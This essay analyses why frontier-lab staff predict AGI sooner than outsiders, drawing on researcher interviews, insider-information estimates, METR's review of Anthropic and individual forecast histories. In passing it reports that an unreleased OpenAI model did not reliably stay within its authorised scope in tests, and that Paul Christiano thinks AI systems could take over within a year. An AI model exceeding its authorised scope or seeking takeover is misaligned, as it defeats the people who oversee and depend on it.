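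Opinions usually become correlated when people share data, have similar training and openly discuss one another's views. These conditions are normal in both labs and university departments, so 100 professors who think AGI is decades away may also count as about three independent opinions.

Discussion doesn't reliably make a group's estimates more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) summarises earlier research on people, including a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made estimates converge without making them more accurate. Later work found that the effect depends on who influences whom. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert panels whose questions had since been answered and found that agreement among the experts did not predict a panel's performance.

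Polling the staff can also mislead an outsider when colleagues learn from each other honestly. If 100 colleagues compare forecasts and each then reports the group's average, all of them are better informed than before, but the first report already contains everything the group knows, so the other 99 add nothing.

### The interviews with 25 researchers

The most direct evidence on how these pressures work comes from Field and colleagues. In August and September 2025 they invited 182 researchers to talk about the automation of AI research, and 25 (14%) agreed. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant for 40 to 60 minutes and removed the participants' names.

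Participants were asked whether AI systems that contribute meaningfully to building frontier models would come from steady improvement of current methods (a "clear path") or would first need conceptual breakthroughs ("major obstacles"). Participants with the same employer often gave the same answer.

| Where they worked | Number | Roles | View of the route to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
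| Frontier labs | 7 | Research scientists | Mostly a clear path |
| Formerly at frontier labs | 4 | Research scientists | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | Three professors, one postdoctoral fellow, five PhD students | Spread across the range, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other companies | 3 | Two Big Tech scientists, one startup founder | Mostly major obstacles |
| Nonprofits | 2 | One forecasting researcher, one research scientist | Mostly major obstacles |

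A lab researcher expected that a model very good at coding would become good at machine-learning research with a little more work, and then superhuman at it. A PhD student thought current language models could not produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. But people's employers did not determine their views. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected the change to be gradual.

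Sixteen of the 25 participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked elsewhere. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility that AI systems could improve themselves.

The mixed views of the four former lab staff have more than one possible explanation. People who leave a lab may lose a belief that their colleagues had sustained, or they may leave because they never fully shared it.

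All seven lab researchers described regular discussions of self-improving AI at work. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about it and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join these discussions, whereas in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. A PhD student said that academics who bring up such scenarios may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

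Together, the participants named all four explanations for the labs' early AGI dates. The lab researchers' remark about "deep believers" leaving academia is the selection argument. The more sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors rather than peer reviewers, and so have reason to exaggerate. The startup founder said a lab must raise another $20 billion every year. A former lab researcher gave more weight to experience. He said staff remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier, and the objections from those years that turned out to be false.

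Participants who knew Chinese or European researchers described more scepticism among them. A professor in China said that when he writes about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a social network, readers think it is impossible or far off. In his view, Chinese AI companies want to build applications and make money. Participants with German and British experience also reported doubts, and one contrasted this scepticism with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

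Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative because so few participants could make them. The Chinese case suggests that building AI models does not by itself lead people to expect an intelligence explosion, although staff there may have seen weaker systems than their American counterparts had. A lab with offices in California and Europe could run a better test by comparing the forecasts of staff in both places who have the same access to its models. If the Californians gave much earlier dates, local culture would be a likely cause.

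### How much weight the interviews can bear

The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who agreed to talk about automated AI research probably think about it more than their colleagues do, which weakens the finding that every lab participant discusses it regularly.

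The first author alone devised the categories and applied them to the interviews, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. To compare views between employers, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify one transcript at a time. Their published example prompt included the participant's type of employer. If the prompts about the "clear path" did the same, the model may have leaned towards the answer people expect from a lab researcher or an academic, a risk that hiding the employer would have removed.

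With groups this small, a single misclassified answer could matter. If all seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the labs' favour about 3% of the time. If one lab researcher and one academic swapped answers, the figure would be 23%.

The interviews also had no set question about when AGI will arrive. Someone can see a clear path to automated research and still expect it to take 15 years. The study is therefore better evidence of what people feel able to discuss at work than of how much their workplace lengthens or shortens their forecasts.

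### Accounts from inside the labs

*Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's account, describes a less uniform company than the interviews suggest. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there, and he found "no single OpenAI experience". When he asked about the next quarter's research plan, he learned there wasn't one, because researchers largely chose their own problems. He saw much more work on practical risks, such as hate speech and bioweapons, than on an intelligence explosion. He helped launch a coding product, so he may have heard less of the talk described by the research scientists whom Field and colleagues interviewed.

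His account contains few signs that managers imposed a view, though executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, where the whole company could see what they thought. When he left, he wrote that the path to AGI was a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He gave no date for AGI but treated its arrival as something that hardly needed arguing for.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, she said she had asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and most expected few jobs to be left for the teenager. She described a "quiet consensus", across very different political beliefs, that AI would displace large numbers of workers within a few years.

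Researchers who speak off the record gain little by promoting their employer, so the consensus is probably sincere, but they may not have reached it independently. Sun also described the AI industry as very insular, and people who hear the same forecast at work and at parties can all sincerely believe it for the same few reasons.

The same accounts suggest that dissenters face consequences, but mostly when they want more caution. According to Sun, "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for anyone who would slow AI down, and it discourages young people from working on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety there were "increasingly marginalized". He went on to lead *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives during 2027, so he is not an example of someone sidelined for expecting AGI late. Fortune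 (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he asked other lab researchers whether to "put your head down" because the technology was coming anyway. He was objecting to the conditions under which labs build AI, and in warning about "the next few years" he assumed that it was coming soon.

There is much less evidence that labs punish staff for predicting late dates for AGI. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI after nearly seven years because he thought the whole industry was stuck refining one approach, according to *Jerry Tworek* (2026), an online summary of a podcast. That view is closer to the kind of dissent that would lead to a later forecast, but the summary doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI penalised him for it.

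Stories about past sceptics may influence lab staff more than penalties do. In a 2024 tribute to Ilya Sutskever, which thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI*, Greg Brockman recalled that a 1962 book had motivated them both in OpenAI's early days. The book opens with experts who declared the lightbulb, flight and reaching orbit impossible shortly before each happened. These stories correctly show that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but they leave out the sceptics who were right, including those who doubted AGI researchers' predictions before 2000.

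### Whether academic culture makes forecasts late

Academics may have biases of their own that push their forecasts later. In *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated* (2023), Hoskins argued that universities reward novel ideas, while progress had come mainly from making one existing design larger. If scaling alone produced AGI, much academic work would be a dead end, which gives academics a motive to believe that scaling will fail. Researchers trained to look for deep theories also tend not to count engineering gains as real progress. Academics lacked access to the newest models, and many had started their careers when neural networks barely worked.

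People can reach different forecasts without any difference in motive, simply because they have watched the field for different lengths of time. Suppose AI advanced by one unit a year for 20 years and by three units a year for the next ten, and AGI is 30 units away. A professor who has watched the field for all 30 years and extrapolates from the average, 1.67 units a year, expects AGI in 18 years. An engineer who arrived five years ago has seen only three units a year and expects it in ten. Which forecast is closer depends on whether the recent pace lasts.

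One professor in Field and colleagues' study called scepticism a cultural habit in universities, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". This habit would tend to make academics' forecasts later, because doubting a claim about AGI makes them look more competent than accepting it does.

Defenders of the academics reply that their scepticism was justified because AI researchers have overpromised for decades. They can also accuse Hoskins of the genetic fallacy, since the same reasoning would dismiss any engineer who owns shares in a lab. Hoskins's account also makes every forecast of late AGI look like denial, so readers cannot use it to recognise a well-founded one.

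His prediction that most experts would not change their dates in response to scaling has done poorly. The median HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and December 2024 rounds. University computer scientists also barely differed from industry staff in the LEAP surveys, which suggests that academic culture does not shape beliefs strongly, though few of those industry staff work at frontier labs.

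Fear of ridicule explains professors' silence better than it explains their survey answers, because colleagues don't see the questionnaires. It also seems to matter less for people with secure reputations. A year after the interviews, Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Hilary Greaves of Oxford joined lab leaders in signing the September paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A PhD student who needs a job might still hesitate to raise the subject.

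Journalists can fall into a sceptical habit too. Sun said her editors almost always ask whether a claim about AI's abilities is "just marketing", and that this reflex is becoming a bias of its own. To counter it, she talks to companies, academics, policy people and independent experts, and takes a claim more seriously when many of these groups agree.

The correlation formula supports her method. At r = 0.3, a reporter who consults 100 lab staff hears the equivalent of 3.3 independent opinions. If she consults 50 lab staff and 50 professors, and the two groups' errors are unrelated, she hears the equivalent of 6.4. Both groups read many of the same papers, so their errors are probably related. If the correlation between members of different groups is 0.1, she hears the equivalent of about 4.8, still nearly 50% more than from lab staff alone.

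## What insiders know that outsiders do not

A journalist who consults many institutions still can't learn what only one lab's staff have seen. An engineer who has worked for months with an unreleased model may expect AGI sooner than a professor does simply because the engineer is better informed.

### What stays private, and for how long

Lab staff use models that the lab hasn't released. They see the results of training runs, such as how much a model improves when trained with more computing power, and they know the methods behind those results. They have data on how much AI speeds up the lab's own research, and they experience the changing tools in their daily work.

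Some of what insiders know becomes public within weeks, and some never does. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collected several cases in *How useful is the information you get* (2026).

| Evidence | Example | How long it stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | OpenAI's GPT-4 | About 7 months from the end of pretraining to release |
| Unreleased model and its method | OpenAI's o1 | About 10 months |
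| Test results | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 month after Anthropic began using it internally |
| Productivity data | Share of Anthropic's research that Claude led in February 2026 | About 7 months |
| Productivity data | The same share for August 2026 | About 1 month |
| Research method | How labs train a model's character | Mostly still private |

OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model. After pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, it learned by trial and error to work through a problem in writing before answering. An early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, about ten months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

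A training result can affect timelines before anyone builds a new model. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. Labs had been building models that were too large for their data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew this, according to Shlegeris, so they could expect better models from the same budget before outsiders could.

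Direct experience is the hardest evidence to pass on. In the early days of ChatGPT, an OpenAI employee commented on the post *the ai explosion might never happen* that such tools were already speeding up AI research "barely, but noticeably". The employee also saw a clear path to automating more of it. Readers had no figures to check, so they had to decide whether to trust the writer.

Public benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models, are a poor substitute for inside knowledge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledged that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic benefits when people rely on its account, but researchers without that interest agree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that benchmarks may not reflect how far labs have automated their research. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026),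 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months

Shlegeris compared taking a job at a frontier lab, where he would see what employees see, with staying outside but getting all his information, including rumours, some months early. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the information came 2.5 months early.

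That is a small number given how closely the labs guard their technology. Employees know some of their own lab's secrets, but labs keep other information from them, and they learn about competitors' work only when everyone else does. Competition pushes labs to release models soon after testing them, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal many of the methods involved. Shlegeris concedes that these developers probably train partly on the output of the leading labs' models, so their methods may be further behind than their results suggest.

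Insiders also fail to foresee things. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most people expected, including employees of American labs. OpenAI kept quiet about the method behind o1, and Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed the other labs already knew it.

Lab leaders should be further ahead of outsiders than their staff are. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee has more than half of the extra information that a chief executive has over an outside researcher like him. If the lead is proportional to this extra information, a chief executive is less than five months ahead of outsiders.

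Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months reflects how useful he thinks inside information would be for making AI go well. He thinks the most valuable part is knowledge of how labs train models to behave and how the companies handle problems. Most of that is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Some technical secrets that he considers unimportant for safety might help more. Insiders' lead in forecasting AGI could therefore be shorter or longer than 2.5 months.

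He also did no formal survey, though he would like someone to do one. His figure is close to the median view of the lab staff he asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked. He often talks to lab researchers and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks, so a professor without such contacts is further behind the labs than he is.

Private evidence can also point towards later dates. Shlegeris thinks, for example, that OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders did that training AI agents by trial and error on long tasks would not by itself bring massive gains in ability. If so, outsiders who expected that method to lead straight to AGI were more optimistic than the lab's evidence justified.

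### Whether a short lead can produce a long gap

If an outsider will have the same information as a lab employee in 2.5 months, and both would interpret it the same way, the employee's forecast date for AGI today should match the outsider's forecast date 2.5 months from now. The part of the gap between their current forecasts that is due to private evidence is then the amount that outside forecasts change in 2.5 months.

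On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the "first general AI system" moved from July 2032 to June 2033 between August and November 2025. It moved 11 months later in about three months, a rate of roughly nine months per 2.5 months. Someone who had seen November's public information in August would therefore have given a later date than other forecasters.

| Forecast | Period | Change | Change in 2.5 months at that speed |
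|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | August to November 2025 | 11 months later | About 9 months later |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 to December 2024 | 19 years earlier | About 6 months earlier |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022 round to 2023 round | 12 years earlier | About 2.5 years earlier |
| Hassabis, far end of his range | December 2025 to October 2026 | 6 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

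None of these speeds is nearly fast enough to account for the gap between insiders and outsiders. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert gave a date about 20 years later than Hassabis had in January. To close that gap in 2.5 months, outsiders would have to move their dates eight years earlier every month. At the AI Impacts surveys' long-run speed, even someone a full year behind the labs would give a date only about 2.2 years later.

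The best objection to the calculation is that averages hide the moments when a lot changes at once. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, months before it released ChatGPT. An employee who used GPT-4 that autumn had already seen much of what would soon help move the surveyed researchers' median by 12 years. For a few months, private evidence might have justified a gap of about a decade. But outsiders got GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in 2024. If private evidence were the main cause of the gap, each release should have closed most of it until the labs had something new that outsiders hadn't seen. Yet lab leaders' dates are still many years earlier than the surveys'.

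### Signs that the lead grew in 2026

Shlegeris expected insiders' lead over outsiders to shrink for a while and then grow. Competition would force labs to release models faster, but one company might eventually use AI to speed up its own research so much that it pulled clearly ahead. It could then keep its best model to itself. He also expected labs to sell finished applications, which reveal less to outsiders about the underlying model than direct access does.

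The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* made a similar argument. It claimed that labs at the time rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but that labs with automated researchers would depend less on consumers and might want to hide their progress from rivals and governments. AI workers would also make secrets easier to keep, because a company can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. The essay acknowledged that raising billions of dollars for a product nobody can use would be harder.

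In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, or "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and none of it reached AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

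Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and noted that it used its own models to rate the work. Each task's level also depends on a threshold, so if Claude improved gradually and many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest gain could have moved a quarter of the work into that level. Even so, Anthropic's engineers watched the change for months before anyone outside saw a number.

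The labs also held back more models. Anthropic finished training three models in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). All three were still unreleased on 5 November, so staff could have used the oldest for at least three months. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's staff could still learn from those tests.

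On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outsiders can check the results, but without the model they don't know how many problems it failed to solve or how much help it needed, while OpenAI's researchers can find out.

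### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of how private information affects people's views comes from outsiders who had temporary access to it. From 12 August to 29 October, staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed about 15 people.

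METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR calculated a figure of 1.9 times from benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

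METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, an outsider could argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

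Private evidence is the most natural explanation for why METR's staff moved towards the labs' view, since Anthropic's recruiters didn't choose them and shares in the company are unlikely to be the reason.

This evidence can move a forecast by far more than 2.5 months, because a faster pace shortens the whole remaining wait. The table shows how long AGI would take at each pace, under the generous assumptions that the pace lasts and that progress on benchmarks is progress towards AGI.

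| Pace compared with the old one | Wait, if 10 years at the old pace | Wait, if 25 years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (top of Greenblatt's expected range) | 7.7 years | 19.2 years |
| 1.7 times (Haiku 5.5 system card) | 5.9 years | 14.7 years |
| 1.9 times (METR, with unreleased models) | 5.3 years | 13.2 years |

If an outsider had shared Greenblatt's expectation, their forecast would have been 2.4 years too late in the shorter case and six in the longer one. If they had believed the system card, it would have been only 0.6 or 1.5 years too late, because Anthropic had already published most of the news.

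This evidence is also too recent to explain many of the labs' early dates for AGI. METR dates the acceleration to about October 2025, and Amodei had already named 2026 or 2027 by then. He did not base that date on this evidence, though private evidence may have kept him from changing his mind. Metaculus forecasters were moving their dates later in the same months that Anthropic's pace was picking up.

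In August, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

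METR thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its definition of dramatic acceleration. Anyone who had read the private report in August was therefore about two or three months ahead of the public. That is close to Shlegeris's guess, but it is only one case.

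Outsiders still can't check most of METR's evidence. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

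Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). If those evaluators recorded their median dates for AGI on the day they arrived and again three months later, the change would be the closest thing yet to a direct measurement of how much private evidence changes forecasts.

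### Internal data that point to slower progress

Some internal data support the sceptics. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI had released on its own agents' work. He read them as showing that the length of the real research tasks the agents could complete had not grown. He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

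If each unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce r further units, progress is 1/(1 − r) times what it would be without this feedback loop, and the loop sustains itself once r reaches 1. In this simplified model, Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop adds 11% to 25% to progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the loop multiplies progress by 1.8, which requires an r of 0.44. That is two to four times Naam's r, but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs.

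By November the OpenAI data no longer looked flat. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) examined OpenAI's internal time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that its systems complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the time horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark results predicted. Naam argued that real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and cited supporting data from Google.

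METR concedes part of Naam's point, acknowledging that the index behind its 1.9 figure covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI. His evidence and METR's therefore come mostly from different companies, and both could be right about the company they studied.

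How advanced the AI that insiders have seen is may well differ between labs. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. He thought Anthropic's best public models might be more useful to engineers than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, a programmer at a bank could have had better tools than an OpenAI researcher, and working at a lab would be a poor guide to who had seen the most advanced AI.

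### Reading the same evidence differently

Direct experience can mislead the people who have it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and about the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

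The poll and METR's estimate of a doubled pace can both be correct. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and doesn't help with the rest, they do the whole job about twice as fast. But an engineer who applied her own factor of 12 to the whole company would expect ten years of progress in ten months, while a colleague with the same model who used METR's figure would expect it to take five years. Their dates for AGI would be more than four years apart.

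The R&D Automation Index leaves as much room for interpretation. The share of the work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August. If the share keeps rising at that rate, Claude would lead about half the work by February 2027 and 92% by the end of that year. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) would multiply by the same factor every six months. They rose about 35-fold in those six months, from 0.01 to 0.35, so another such rise would take the share to 92% by February 2027.

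Benjamin Todd's view shifted as inside data came out. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), written in the spring, he judged from public data that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. By November he was extrapolating Anthropic's index, and the trend put Claude in the lead on the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year.

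Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI, reported that some prominent people in AI safety said METR's findings made them feel physically ill. Insiders at other labs, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were more sceptical. Sceptics objected that the work lacked rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that there were signs Anthropic's growth in capabilities came from even faster growth in its spending on computing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But labs also use computing power for experiments and for running agents, so METR and the sceptics may be counting different kinds of computing.

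Competitors have a motive to doubt a rival's success, but researchers at METR and Anthropic were also significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) pointed out that outsiders have to guess how much to trust a study that rests on unpublished data.

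Several outsiders shortened their timelines anyway, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thought they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving. He overlooks that a lab's claim is weak evidence to anyone who expects the lab to make it whether or not it is true. Because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, METR, which lacks the labs' commercial motives, contributed mainly by confirming their account.

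## What people say after joining or leaving a lab

METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and then returned to their jobs. A researcher who joins or leaves a frontier lab goes through a similar change. Her pay, colleagues and access to unreleased models all change at about the same time, so comparing her forecasts before and after the move is a rough experiment.

### What each explanation predicts

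If labs reward people for predicting AGI soon, a researcher's public forecast should move earlier when she joins and later when she leaves, because the reward stops. If selection explains the gap between lab staff and outsiders, her forecast should be early before she applies and stay early after she leaves. If colleagues shape her view, her forecast should move earlier over some months at the lab and drift back once she works with other people.

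Private evidence should change a lab employee's AGI forecast soon after she gets access to it. When she leaves, she still knows the last results she saw, so her predicted date stays early for a while. Once outsiders catch up and the lab has newer results she can't see, she changes her forecast only when the public does.

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
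| Pay for statements | Like other researchers | Earlier at once | Later, once she has no stake |
| Selection | Already early | Little change | Still early |
| Shared culture | Like other researchers | Earlier over some months | Slowly later |
| Private evidence | Like other researchers | Earlier, if the results point that way | Early, then follows public news |

People who leave a lab often keep their vested shares, so they still have a financial stake in it. If money changed what a researcher believes as well as what she says, she may still hold that belief after she no longer owns the shares.

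People who haven't joined or left a lab also keep changing their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* charts people who have given at least two dated forecasts. Most, including Amodei, moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and to later ones during 2025. Everyone on the chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The chart uses rounded dates and matches up different definitions of AGI, but a trend this broad could easily be mistaken for the effect of joining or leaving a lab. Someone who left a lab at the end of 2024 would probably have given a later date a year afterwards, whatever their reason for leaving. Subtracting the change in forecast of a similar person who didn't change jobs would correct for this.

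### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2018

This subtraction is possible for Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 until April 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive next to those of his colleague Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has not worked at a frontier lab. Both define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

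| When stated | Kokotajlo's position | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not yet at OpenAI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (early; July) | Joining OpenAI | 2029 | 2050 |
| Early 2024 | At OpenAI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around New Year 2025 | Left nine months earlier | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | Outside | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Outside | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Outside | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

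Most of Kokotajlo's change of mind came before OpenAI hired him, as we would expect from selection. His 2018 answers imply a median of roughly 2070. By 2021 his median was about 41 years earlier, and it moved only two more years afterwards.

Kokotajlo's median moved another two years earlier during 2022, reaching 2027 by December. The AI Futures Project gives both early and late 2022 as the time he joined OpenAI, so it isn't clear how much of the shift happened there. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 that summer, and staff could have seen it months before the public did. But in a forum comment he wrote while at OpenAI, Kokotajlo said that although he couldn't discuss all his reasons, outsiders could work out most of them from public information. He had learned some things at OpenAI that shortened his timeline and some that lengthened it.

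Lifland's forecasts are a further reason to doubt that Kokotajlo's job at a lab mattered much. Between early 2022 and early 2024, Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI roughly halved, from about seven and a half years to three and a half. Lifland did not work at a lab, and his expected wait also roughly halved, from 28 years in July 2022 to 14 and a half in January 2024.

Kokotajlo kept his median forecast of 2027 for at least nine months after leaving OpenAI, which counts against the idea that his pay there explained it. In February 2025 he began moving the median later. He mainly cited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, though he suspected that slower gains from pretraining had already influenced his intuitions.

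Comparing the change in Kokotajlo's forecast with the change in Lifland's gives different answers depending on the start date. Between early 2024 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved about three and a half years later and Lifland's moved about three and a half years earlier, which looks like a seven-year effect of leaving OpenAI. If the comparison starts in April 2025, Lifland's forecast moved later by a year more than Kokotajlo's, and the apparent effect disappears.

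Lifland's explanations of his own forecasts show how peers can influence someone who doesn't work at a lab. In 2021 he gave less weight to early AGI dates because he thought people in AI safety were selected for believing in them. In mid-2024 he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributed at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". A forecaster who shares a social circle with former lab staff is therefore not an independent comparison for them.

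### When a former insider's knowledge goes stale

By 2026 Kokotajlo was learning about the labs as an outsider. In April he moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions that some company researchers whom he and Lifland respected expected automated AI research sooner than they did. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a little weight, noting that many other researchers expected it later.

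In its August update, the AI Futures Project used Anthropic's published staff surveys as one input. Staff had estimated in April that AI made them about four times as productive. Kokotajlo's own median for coding was a factor of two, because employees probably overestimate. In his version of the group's model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

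The AI Futures Project then calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that the speedup was already 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the report the biggest reason for their new forecast. All the authors, including Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

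So a man who had spent about two years inside OpenAI thought a result very unlikely when Anthropic's staff had already seen it. That is strong evidence that access to a lab matters, and that the advantage ends after someone leaves. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, reacted to the same report and, according to Mowshowitz, now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has never worked at a frontier lab, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel and the former insiders all changed their views when the evidence became public.

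### Three departures from OpenAI in early 2024

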